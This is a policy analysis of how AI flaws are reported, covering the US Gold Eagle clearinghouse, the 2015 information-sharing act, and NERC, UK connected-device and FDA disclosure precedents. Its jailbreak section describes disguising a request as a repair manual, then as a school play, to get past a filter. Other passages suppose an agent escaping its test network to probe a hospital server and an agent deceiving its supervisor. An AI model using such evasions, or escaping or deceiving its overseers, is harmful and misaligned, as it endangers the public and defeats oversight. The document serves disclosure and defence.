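In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the study that counted the entries for jailbreaks and prompt injections, Piao, Li and Woods reviewed the published policies of 264 AI vendors to see whether each offered a way to report vulnerabilities and what it said about AI. They found no disclosure policy at 36% of the vendors (about 95), and only 18% (about 48) explicitly mentioned AI risks.

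The paper sorts the vendors into three groups by their attitude to AI flaws. Some explain which flaws they want to hear about, some say nothing, and some take a restrictive approach. Silence may discourage researchers nearly as much as a refusal, because they can't tell whether the vendor will welcome a report of a jailbreak or treat the jailbreak as a breach of its terms of use.

The study measures what vendors promise, so it can't show how they behave. A company without a policy may still fix a flaw that someone reports by email, while one with an excellent policy may ignore reports. The figures also count a small start-up the same as a company with hundreds of millions of users. But a written policy is the easiest thing a customer or regulator could require, and more than a third of the vendors would have to write one from scratch.

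### Why jailbreak reports fit badly

Suppose a researcher finds that disguising a request as a page from a repair manual makes three companies' models give instructions they should refuse. She wants to tell all three companies, whereas the image library had only one maintainer.

The first company runs a private bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws, and asks the researcher to sign a confidentiality agreement. Companies have a good reason for such terms, since anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it. But if the agreement covers the jailbreak prompt, she can no longer warn the other two companies. She also gives up the threat of publication, the only penalty an outside finder controls.

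A company that receives a report of a jailbreak in its model can rate the flaw as minor and close the report. Flaws in ordinary software have public severity scores, which are often inaccurate but give both sides a common scale. Jailbreaks have no equivalent that most developers accept. The rating depends on what the model is supposed to refuse, how dangerous its answer is, and how often the jailbreak works. The company decides what its model should refuse and usually has the best data on the other two factors. It also benefits from a low rating, which means a smaller bounty and less urgent work.

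The third company adds a filter and reports the flaw as fixed. The researcher changes the repair manual to a school play, and the jailbreak works again one time in fifty. She may consider this the same flaw, while the company may call it a new one. A CVE numbering authority is unlikely to settle this, because the company could argue that CVE's rules don't require an identifier for the jailbreak.

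Her request may also have broken each company's terms of use. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, argue that independent researchers lack legal protection, so many don't report the flaws they find. Others tell only one developer. The Frontier Model Forum's collection of jailbreaks could help if one of the three companies added hers, but she would have no way of knowing whether it had.

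### A common form and a coordination centre

Longpre and Appel summarise a proposal by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields to address several of these problems together. Researchers would follow a checklist for good-faith testing and describe each flaw in a standard AI Flaw Report. Developers would pay bounties for flaws and adopt legal language that protects such research. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send reports to everyone affected.

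The researcher with the repair manual would fill in one form. The centre would work out which models might be vulnerable and contact all three companies, and perhaps a fourth she hadn't thought of. If the companies later disagreed about whether the school play was a new flaw, they would at least have the same description of it.

The common reporting form, which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues also propose in *FLARE-AI*, is probably the easiest part to put into practice, because companies can accept it without changing what they count as a flaw or how quickly they respond. A government could also require companies to accept the form without settling those harder questions. The CVE programme spread in a similar way, with participants agreeing on names for vulnerabilities without first agreeing on disclosure windows.

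A coordination centre would be harder to build. It would hold many jailbreaks that still work, which criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. It would need funding for staff, who would need access to many companies' models to check reports. Because jailbreaks are so easy to reword, staff would also have to merge many near-identical reports.

Keeping warnings private is also harder with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The centre could tell the developer about a jailbreak, but the developer can't change the copies people already have. The people running those copies would need the warning too, and sending it to thousands of strangers comes close to publishing the jailbreak.

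The centre could not force a company to respond. Publishing a jailbreak would do little to protect users, but it would embarrass the developer, so the threat of publication might still get a response unless the researcher has already signed away the right to publish.

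## What does the US government's clearinghouse add, and what protects those who share?

The coordination centre that Longpre and Appel propose would handle flaws in AI models. Since July 2026, the US government has run a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for flaws that AI models find in ordinary software. It receives vulnerability reports, checks and merges them, and passes them on. Companies can decline to use it. Those that take part rely mainly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing act) for legal protection, and that law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

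### The order behind Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The clearinghouse has to find and confirm flaws itself, decide which repairs come first, help distribute the patches, and coordinate scanning so that participants don't all search the same code. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director (a White House official), CISA, and the National Security Agency (NSA).

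The order commands only government agencies. It required CISA, for example, to issue directives on protecting federal systems, which led to the June directive on patching. No rule requires companies to contact the clearinghouse.

A second part of the order covers AI models before release. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The criteria were still unpublished in September 2026. This part of the order explicitly gives nobody authority to require licences for new models.

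Developers may still hesitate to refuse a voluntary review, which may seem less disruptive than being forced to take a model offline. In June the administration forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model, Claude Fable 5, offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

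### One report's path

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle in mid-July, about two weeks after the order's deadline, and said it was already receiving reports. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Department of War (the Pentagon). The announcement mentions open-source partners and infrastructure companies but doesn't name any.

In the case of the image library, an AI company's model might find the false-size flaw on Monday, and a bank's security team might find it on Tuesday with a different model. If both report it to Gold Eagle, the process should go roughly like this:

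1. Gold Eagle takes in both reports, checks that the crash is real and merges them. CISA describes this part as software for handling AI-generated reports in bulk.
2. If the merged report meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. VINCE is a web platform where finders, maintainers and coordinators can write to each other.
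3. An analyst looks for an existing CVE record or an old case about the same flaw, then puts the finders in touch with the maintainer. Idaho National Laboratory does some of this work for CISA, as its team lead Bean (2026) explains in *Insights into the CVD Process*.
4. The maintainer writes the patch. A senior official told The Record that government and industry engineers would help to set priorities and fix flaws.
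5. Everyone publishes at the same time, which is the aim in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, and Gold Eagle helps get the patch to those who need it.

Merging the reports helps with the duplicates that the CVE pilot leaves unresolved. If two AI companies report the same flaw to the clearinghouse, it can tell them so, but it can't do this if either company reports only to the maintainer.

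A notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* announced that CISA would launch a successor to VINCE, called VINCE-NT, on 17 September and require it for all reports to CISA after 17 November. Finders could still contact CERT/CC through the old platform. The old form accepts a pseudonym, one file of up to 10 MB and one product at a time. That suits a researcher reporting a single crash better than an AI company reporting thousands, which helps explain why CISA wanted a bulk channel in front of it.

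Gold Eagle leaves the rest of the disclosure system in place. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) notes that CISA still directs traditional reports to VINCE, and that companies should report active incidents through existing channels. Numbering authorities still assign CVE identifiers. So if an AI agent breaks into a hospital, Gold Eagle is the right place to report any software flaw the agent used, but not the break-in itself.

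### Doubts about the design

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive found experts sceptical that Gold Eagle could do everything the order calls for. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, said that scans can be coordinated only among "the people inside the tent". Researchers elsewhere will go on searching whatever they like. She thought stopping government agencies from duplicating each other's scans was a more realistic goal.

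Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thought the concern about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become better at sorting real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. That may be true of the companies he deals with, but volunteer maintainers still receive unchecked reports, and a reliable filter would save them a lot of free time.

The experts were most positive about the government telling people which patches matter. It knows a good deal about which industries foreign spies and criminals are targeting, so it could tell a hospital with a hundred pending updates which one to install first. Lorenc called this "a really important role for the government".

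Staffing is a more immediate problem. Moussouris said that CERT/CC lacks the analysts for a programme of this size, and without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. A maintainer who hears about a flaw only through the clearinghouse would lose that time, so a careful finder would also contact the maintainer directly. Lorenc expects most people to go to the maintainer first and to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needs national coordination. Gold Eagle would then receive reports of a small share of flaws, though perhaps the most important ones.

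Critics also disliked the choice of the Treasury. It had some logic, since large banks were among the first users of Mythos, but researchers have built trust in CERT/CC and CISA over decades. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA instead, since Congress had already given it this job. Some critics have interests of their own. Chainguard, for instance, runs Athena, one of several private coordination projects that also include IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell and the Linux Foundation's Akrites. But regardless of Stamos's interests, CISA's loss of more than a thousand staff in 2025 supports his point.

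A central store of unpatched flaws is also a target for attackers. Moussouris asked why an attacker would break into a thousand projects and companies one by one if a single database held all their secrets. When the clearinghouse launched, officials told The Record that they were still building a way to distribute findings without leaks.

The same store of unpatched flaws would be useful to the US government's own hackers. The NSA protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, and a delay in fixing a widely used library would help it break into foreign systems while leaving American ones exposed. The order gives the NSA a consulting role in the clearinghouse, but it sets no rule on which agencies may see unpatched flaws and doesn't ban using them in operations. There is no public evidence that any agency has misused a report, and a finder who also tells the maintainer makes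 the fix harder to delay. Still, a foreign maintainer would have good reason to want written limits on who can see the flaws and how they can be used.

The government doesn't appear to have published any results from Gold Eagle. Moussouris had advised it to establish a baseline at the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The number of duplicates, the average wait and the share of reports that led to a patch would be enough to begin with.

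### What the 2015 sharing act protects

A company that shares security information may fear being sued over what it disclosed, being accused of colluding with rivals, or having a regulator use the report against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses all three fears, but only for "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures".

A threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of attack, a security vulnerability or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat or vulnerability, so a patch or a filter rule would normally qualify. Federal law defines a security vulnerability broadly, as any attribute of "hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help defeat a security control, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

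The liability protection covers sharing itself. If attackers steal a customer's files from an AI company, the act prevents the customer from suing the company for passing on the attackers' methods, but the customer can still sue over the weak security that let the attackers in. The antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange indicators and help each other with defence, but not fix prices. It answers part of the Frontier Model Forum's request for clearer antitrust guidance, at least for information that meets the act's definitions.

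The act also bars federal and state authorities from using shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action. That protection may not apply when an AI agent has broken into someone's system, because it covers only lawful activities. The act lets the government use shared information to prosecute some crimes, including computer intrusion, and Executive Order 14409 makes prosecuting AI-assisted intrusion a priority. A developer whose agent escaped by accident has a good defence, because the crime requires intent, but doesn't have the kind of immunity a pilot can get for reporting an honest mistake.

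For reports to the government, the liability protection also generally depends on using a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. A report through CISA's platform probably meets that condition, while an email to a Treasury official may not. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had published no guidance on confidentiality, and advised companies to consider how regulators might use submitted information.

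Wiley's lawyers suggest that contract terms could fill some of the gaps. A contract can require the Treasury to keep information confidential, but it can't stop a third party from suing or exempt anyone from antitrust law.

### Which AI findings fit the definitions

Congress wrote the definitions in 2015 with human attackers and conventional software in mind. They fit some AI findings much better than others.

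| What a company shares | Does the act cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that a model found in the image library | Almost certainly | The definition doesn't depend on who or what found the flaw |
| The patch for it | Almost certainly | It is a defensive measure |
| A planted instruction that makes an AI agent send out private files | Probably | It defeats a control that protects data |
| A jailbreak that makes a model give dangerous instructions | Doubtful | The safeguard protects the public more than a computer system, and the act excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service |
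| An account of how an agent almost left its test environment | Partly | The weakness it used qualifies, but much of the surrounding record may not |

The hardest case is a near miss, such as when an agent finds an open connection in its test network and begins to probe a hospital's server before a monitor stops it. The open connection would count as a vulnerability, even if a careless test procedure caused it rather than faulty code. The probing is probably a threat, since the act covers actions that may lead to unauthorised harm, even if they fail.

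But other developers would want to know more than that, including much of the evidence that members would keep under SAFE's draft. The act covers only the information needed to describe the threat, and companies must remove unrelated personal information before sharing. An engineer's mistaken approval may be both the most instructive part of the incident and the least protected. The act probably wouldn't cover a near miss at all if an agent deceived its supervisor without touching a security control.

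Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he could make a good argument that the law's existing text covers "a lot of what we need for AI". He would still like Congress to update it for things like distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model.

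### A law on short extensions

The act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed during the government shutdown that followed. Congress has since extended it through temporary funding bills. It has lapsed twice in all, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The most recent extension moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

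The defence bill that the House has passed would renew the act through 2035. According to MeriTalk, the bill's Section 1706 would also define artificial intelligence, update the government's sharing procedures and require it to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time. A definition of AI wouldn't by itself settle whether a near miss counts as a threat indicator. In the Senate, a July vote to begin debate on the bill failed 50 to 46. The Democrats' leader cited military action involving Iran and the overall level of spending, neither of which concerns the act.

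The objection to the act itself comes from Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal if it included his amendment barring the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bipartisan bills for a ten-year renewal and blames Paul for blocking them. He has also accused Paul of confusing the act with the agency CISA, whose contacts with social media companies under President Biden angered Paul.

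Paul may soon lose his veto. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and will then choose the committee's chair. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsored one of his bills. A long renewal therefore looks more likely in 2027 than in December 2026.

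The act expires in December, on the same day government funding runs out, unless Congress extends it. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that, in early December, Congress had not agreed on spending totals. The White House had already sent Congress its requests for another stopgap bill, which would be the easiest way to extend the act again.

The harm from a lapse is less certain than officials suggest. One told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal, but he was urging Congress to renew the act and had reason to put it strongly. CISA's authority to receive vulnerability reports comes from a separate statute, so the clearinghouse could continue to operate. People who found flaws also reported them to maintainers for decades before the act existed.

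Daniel hasn't seen "too much change" in sharing since the long-term authority ended, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. His evidence comes mainly from companies that already share and have procedures for it. An AI company deciding whether to send incident logs to its rivals for the first time is more likely to wait. One of Peters's bills would have retroactively protected companies that shared during the law's 2025 lapse.

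### Can a protected channel enforce anything?

In The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026), Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State describes the American approach as a bet on voluntary sharing. That approach relies heavily on barring regulators from using shared reports for enforcement. For example, a bank can tell Gold Eagle that an unpatched flaw affects 400 of its servers because its regulator can't use the report to fine it.

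For the same reason, Gold Eagle would make a poor compliance system. If Congress removed the bar and let regulators punish what they found in the reports, the bank's lawyers would tell it to stop reporting. Congress would then have to make reporting compulsory and pay inspectors to find what companies left out.

The act lets regulators use shared information to inform new cybersecurity rules, but not against the company that sent it. If the reports showed that banks typically took six weeks to patch critical flaws, a regulator could require them to do it in two and check compliance through its own inspections. Companies might share a little less if they expected stricter rules to follow, but this is a weaker deterrent than the fear of a fine, because one company withholding its reports would hardly change the rule.

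Banks may come under pressure to use Gold Eagle even without a new rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests that federal banking agencies could refer to Gold Eagle in guidance on how they expect banks to manage vulnerabilities. New York's financial regulator has already recommended that firms review whether they detect and fix flaws quickly enough, according to Wiley's lawyers. A bank could ignore such guidance without breaking the law, but it would have to explain why at its next examination. AI developers have no comparable examiner, so this pressure would affect the banks that receive Gold Eagle's warnings much more than the companies whose models find the flaws.

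Legislators could also leave the protected channel unchanged and add a compulsory one, as the pending US incident-reporting rule would for critical infrastructure. A developer would have to send the regulator a short factual report and could still share the technical details with other companies under the 2015 act, though its lawyers would probably check those details against the report first.

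## When has a voluntary industry code become law?

Legislators have several times added penalties to codes that companies had followed voluntarily. American electricity companies wrote reliability rules for themselves and then asked Congress to make them enforceable. British officials wrote a code for connected devices, such as doorbell cameras, and turned part of it into law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommended coordinated disclosure for six years before Congress let it require the practice.

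### NERC: the industry body that became the enforcer

Neighbouring power grids in North America are connected, so one company's mistake can black out another company's customers. In 1968, three years after a huge blackout in the north-east, utilities founded a reliability council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, First and Faugust (2025) explain that its early rules relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Both are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which now oversees NERC, so they give the regulator's side.

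Peer pressure looked less dependable in the 1990s, as electricity markets opened to competition and neighbouring utilities became rivals. In 1997 a panel that NERC had set up recommended giving NERC the authority to enforce mandatory standards under federal oversight. A Department of Energy task force largely agreed. The model was the American securities industry, where exchanges and brokers' associations discipline their own members under a federal regulator.

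NERC then led the drafting of the law it wanted. In February 1999 its board approved a text backed by private, public and cooperative utilities, large electricity users and the energy trader Enron. Members of Congress put it into several bills, none of which passed.

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit about 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada. According to FERC's *Statement* (2007), a joint US-Canadian task force found that several companies had caused it by violating NERC's voluntary standards. This finding was especially damaging for a voluntary scheme because the industry already had rules against what went wrong. On 8 August 2005 Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which included NERC's text almost word for word as section 215 of the Federal Power Act.

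Section 215 left the engineering rules to one organisation, chosen by FERC, which would write and enforce them. FERC chose NERC in July 2006. NERC submitted 107 standards, and FERC approved 83 of them in *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007). Those 83 took effect on 4 June 2007, and companies faced sanctions from 18 June, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*. FERC said that companies should keep following the rest voluntarily as good utility practice, according to NERC's *Milestones* (2014). NERC's president, Rick Sergel, said that voluntary guidelines had "worked very well to a point, but they were not enough", according to ElectricNet (2007).

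A power company can't avoid these standards by leaving NERC. Section 215 covers all users, owners and operators of the interconnected grid, and NERC can register companies without their consent. The maximum fine, initially $1 million per violation per day, had risen with inflation to $1,584,648 by 2025.

The voluntary council never had to decide so precisely whom to register. FERC initially proposed a broad definition of the grid. Municipalities objected that it could bring in hundreds of small organisations with little or no effect on reliability, and FERC kept NERC's narrower definition, which generally covers lines of 100 kilovolts and above. The register has usually held between 1,200 and 1,400 companies, but it recently grew to more than 1,800 after FERC pushed NERC to add more wind and solar operators.

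Enforcement began clumsily. NERC and the regional bodies that work for it learned of more than 1,200 violations in 2008 and documented each one equally thoroughly, even if it had not endangered the grid. By 2009 the backlog worried the industry, and NERC began moving towards a system that concentrates on serious risks. Companies settle nearly all cases. FERC has re-examined the evidence from scratch only once, when it upheld a $52,000 fine. The effect of enforcement on reliability is harder to measure than the amount of enforcement, because blackouts on the scale of 2003 are too rare to compare from year to year.

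The prospect of fines has also slowed the writing of new standards. NERC told FERC in 2024 that companies trying to limit their legal risk can stall the drafting, and it planned to delay enforcing some new standards after they took effect. The Open Secure AI Alliance, by contrast, published its draft of SAFE eight days after its launch. Its members would probably have taken longer to agree on the draft if missing the four-day deadline could cost them a million dollars.

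### Why the E-ISAC is kept apart

NERC also runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which dates from 1999. Electricity companies use it to warn each other about cyber and physical threats. NERC therefore seeks information about the security problems of companies it can fine.

Suppose a utility discovers that attackers entered a control system through an old password that a NERC standard required it to change. Other utilities need to know that same day how the attack worked, because the attackers may target them next. But an honest account would reveal that the utility hadn't changed the password, which is evidence of a violation.

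NERC tries to solve this by separating the two jobs. Its code of conduct bars E-ISAC staff from sharing information about possible violations and compliance staff from seeking it from the E-ISAC, according to a NERC statement in Utility Dive. The two staffs are separate, and a firewall divides their networks. The utility can therefore send its warning without reporting itself. But it gets no immunity, and an auditor who finds the old password independently can still start a case.

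The separation may not be enough to reassure everyone. Utility Dive describes a commission's report that found the structure may still be hindering some efforts and called this "an obstacle without an obvious solution". Moving the E-ISAC out of NERC would make the separation more convincing, but the commission thought the centre would probably lose important funding and relationships. If a government ever gave SAFE the power to fine its members, SAFE would need a similar separation, and its reviewers would have to work on one side of it.

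### The British code for connected devices

The British case is the closest to AI disclosure, because a public channel for vulnerability reports was one of only three requirements that became law. It began with the *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security*, which covers everyday objects with an internet connection (the "Internet of Things", or IoT). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published the code in draft in March 2018 and in final form that October. DCMS wrote it with the National Cyber Security Centre after consulting industry, consumer associations and academics. It was an industry code in that companies were supposed to follow it, but officials wrote it, unlike NERC's rules.

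The code has thirteen guidelines. The second calls for every company that provides connected devices or services to offer a public point of contact as part of a vulnerability disclosure policy, and to act on reports in a timely manner. Inside Global Tech's *IoT Update* (2018) noted that the final version changed the draft's "must" to "shall" or "should". The CVE Board planned the reverse change for its rule on bundled flaws.

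In June 2020 the European standards body ETSI published EN 303 645, a baseline security standard for consumer devices that restated the code's guidelines as provisions a tester could check. Few manufacturers had acted on the code by then. *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (IoT Alliance Australia, March 2020) cited an IoT Security Foundation figure that 86.7% of 330 device makers gave outsiders no way to report a vulnerability. The foundation, an industry body, wanted the government to make basic security compulsory.

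Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its security rules took effect on 29 April 2024. The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Regulations 2023* turned three of the thirteen guidelines into duties and narrowed two of them considerably.

| Subject | The code of 2018 | The law since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Avoid default passwords | Passwords must be unique to each product or chosen by the user |
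| Vulnerability reports | Offer a public contact and a disclosure policy; act on reports in a timely manner | Publish a contact, and say when a reporter will receive an acknowledgement and updates |
| Software updates | Keep software up to date | Publish the minimum period for which security updates will be available |

The requirement on vulnerability reports does not oblige makers to act on them. If a researcher finds that strangers can watch a doorbell camera's video, the maker has to tell her where to report it and when she will hear back. But the maker sets its own timetable for answering, and this requirement contains no deadline for a repair. An inspector can check compliance by opening a web page, but would need an engineer, and possibly a court, to judge whether a repair was "timely".

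The regulations also use adoption by reference, but cautiously. A manufacturer counts as having met the reporting requirement if it follows provision 5.2-1 of EN 303 645, or if it follows three paragraphs of ISO/IEC 29147, the standard for companies that choose to practise disclosure, and publishes how its process works. The regulations cite dated editions of both standards, so later revisions don't change the law. Under an amendment, a product that carries a current security label from Japan or Singapore also qualifies. All of these routes are optional, and a manufacturer can instead follow the regulations directly.

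Importers and distributors have duties too, according to Global Compliance News' *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* (2025), so a shop has its own reasons to ask whether a supplier complies. The Act allows fines of up to £10 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### Uptake before and after the law

The consultancy Copper Horse has surveyed makers of popular connected devices for the IoT Security Foundation every year since 2018. It picks companies whose products are sold in shops around the world and checks whether each gives security researchers a way to report a flaw. It also checks whether the company's policy says when researchers can expect an answer, as UK law requires.

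While no British law was in force, the share of makers with a channel rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 27.1% in 2022. It fell to 24.0% in 2023, when the researchers expanded their list from 332 makers to 446, adding many lesser-known ones. The table gives later figures from *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) and *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026). The rows for shops add up the results for the same retailers each year.

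| Share of makers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All makers: any reporting channel | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |
| All makers: channel and reply times | 9.4% | 21.2% | 27.7% |
| Popular products in three UK shops: any channel | 56% | 69% | 87% |
| Popular products in five EU shops: any channel | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| Popular products in three US shops: any channel | 38% | 45% | 78% |

The law's effect on the first row is hard to judge. The share rose 11.6 points in the year the law took effect, but it had already been growing by more than four points a year, and it grew at almost the same average rate from 2022 to 2025. Panesar and colleagues conclude that adoption is not accelerating and would not reach 100% until about 2040. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because the makers they added in 2023 lowered the later figures. On the longer list alone, the share rose by more than eight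 points a year.

The second row is better evidence that the law mattered. The number of makers that publish both a channel and reply times rose from 42 to 97 in one year. A company that only wanted to hear from researchers might not think to promise reply times, but British law requires it. Neve and Rogers also list more than a dozen companies whose websites refer to the Act, and some of the newer policies are in the legal section of the site, where researchers are unlikely to look.

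The figures for shops suggest that the law was working, but they do not establish it. British and EU shops were level in 2023, but the British ones led by more than seven points in 2024 and more than nine in 2025. American shops improved most, however, without a comparable national law. This may be partly because multinational companies publish one policy for every country. A change in method probably also contributed. In 2025 the researchers began limiting the American and EU samples to 15 makers per shop, as they already did in Britain, and the makers of a shop's best-selling products are more likely to have a policy. At Walmart, the number with a policy went from 8 of 29 makers to 11 of 15.

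The list is global and includes makers that may sell nothing in Britain, so none of these figures is a compliance rate. The figures for British shops come closer, since everything they sell to consumers there has to comply unless exempt. In 2025, all 15 makers checked at each of Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a disclosure channel, but only 9 of 15 did at Amazon UK. A chain with a limited range can question each supplier, which is much harder for a marketplace with thousands of sellers.

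Disclosure policies are more common among makers of devices for businesses, even though the Act covers only consumer products. In a separate sample of 48 such companies, 42 had a policy in 2023 and 44 had one in 2025. Business customers often ask about security before they buy, so their purchasing conditions may have led companies to adopt policies when pressure from consumers could not. Another possible explanation is that the companies in this sample are larger.

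A company can publish a disclosure policy that is of little use. Casio had no reporting channel in 2023 and opened one after the law came in, but outsiders couldn't open its web form because the permissions were wrong. Citizen's policy covered the app for its smartwatch but not the watch itself. The barbecue maker Weber seems to have adopted a policy because of the law. According to HackerOne, the platform that hosts the policy, Weber handled only a third of its reports within the recommended times. Some of those reports may have been difficult, but Weber would comply with the law either way as long as it followed whatever policy it had published.

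### Medical devices: disclosure as a condition of sale

The British regulations generally exempt medical devices, which have their own rules. In the United States, the FDA's nonbinding guidance of December 2016, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, encouraged makers to adopt a coordinated disclosure policy and referred them to ISO/IEC 29147.

It also offered them something in return. A maker that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health normally has to report the correction to the FDA. For security flaws, the agency said it did not intend to enforce this duty if the maker met four conditions:

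- it knew of no deaths or serious injuries from the flaw;
- it told its customers within 30 days of learning about the flaw;
- it fixed the flaw, or reduced the risk to an acceptable level, within 60 days;
- it took an active part in an information-sharing body.

The FDA made voluntary sharing more attractive by waiving a reporting duty it could already enforce. A maker of infusion pumps, for example, could avoid filing a formal report by joining an information-sharing body and acting quickly. Most AI regulators have no similar duty to waive.

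The law followed years of security concerns rather than a single disaster. In 2015 the FDA advised hospitals to stop using one model of infusion pump because an attacker could change the dose over a hospital's network. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals in England. In 2018 the FDA said it was considering asking Congress for new powers, including one to require disclosure policies. Congress granted them on 29 December 2022 in a large spending bill, which added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

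Section 524B applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that wants to sell one must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the sale, including its procedures for coordinated disclosure. The company must also list the device's software components and have processes for issuing patches. These requirements took effect for applications submitted from 29 March 2023, but the FDA generally waited until October to turn applications away for lacking these documents.

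A company can't sell the device without the plan. The FDA doesn't need to search for offenders, because every company has to come to it for permission, and it asks for the plan when the company most wants to cooperate. American AI developers don't have to seek similar permission, because the review of new models under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

Almost every newly approved device should now have a disclosure plan, because applications without one fail. Counting the plans would therefore show little about whether companies answer researchers, because the FDA could approve a good plan from a company that later ignores their reports. The law also leaves out much older equipment. A pump approved in 2015 falls outside section 524B unless its maker applies for approval of a change, and hospitals often keep such devices for ten years or more.

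### The cases side by side

| | Electricity (NERC) | Connected devices (UK) | Medical devices (FDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | The blackout of August 2003 | None shortly before the Act; in 2016 attackers had hijacked thousands of cameras and routers | No single event; several scares from 2015 onwards |
| Measurable requirement | 83 standards, which auditors check | Contact details and reply times on a website | A disclosure plan in the application |
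| Existing regulator | FERC, until then mainly a regulator of energy markets | The product safety office | The FDA, which already approved devices |
| Support from large firms | Strong; the industry drafted the law | Consulted on the code; an industry body campaigned for compulsion | Several large makers already had disclosure policies |
| Penalty | Up to $1.58 million per violation per day | Up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | No permission to sell |
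| Years from code to law | 37 from the founding of the council; 6 from the industry's draft | 4 to the Act; 5½ until it took effect | 6 |

In all three cases, the government already had an agency that could take on the work, and the requirement was one it could check. The British and American disclosure rules are also modest. They require a company to have a channel or a plan, but neither sets a disclosure window, which is what Anthropic, OpenAI and Project Zero disagree about.

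The cases differ most in what prompted them. Two of the laws passed without a sudden disaster. In NERC's history, a major blackout in 1965 led utilities to found a voluntary council, while another in 2003 led to a statute. By 2003 the industry already had a finished text, and investigators could identify the rules companies had broken. Like the 1965 blackout, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has so far led to a voluntary response, with a proposal for another voluntary body.

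The table includes only codes that became law, so it can't show that the features they share are enough to make a code binding. Many other codes probably had a willing regulator, a checkable requirement and the support of large companies but never became law. Large companies sometimes support a code precisely because they hope it will make a law unnecessary. Estimating how often this happens, or how likely a new code is to become law, would require studying the bodies that stayed voluntary as well as these three successes.

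The bottom row has a similar flaw. It includes only codes whose wait has ended, so four to six years is probably too short an estimate for a code picked at random. By the summer of 2003, NERC had been waiting for Congress for four years, even though it had a federal regulator to work with, written standards, a draft statute and the backing of most of its industry. In a table drawn up at the start of that August, it would have been listed as a failure.

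## What happens when reporting vulnerabilities to the state is compulsory?

The European Union and China require companies to tell the government about particular flaws, and this duty can apply before a patch exists. The EU's rule covers only flaws that attackers are already using, while China's covers every flaw a company finds in its products. Britain requires makers of connected devices to tell researchers where to send reports, and the FDA requires makers of medical devices to plan for handling them, but neither rule obliges a company to tell the government about a particular flaw.

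### What Article 14 requires

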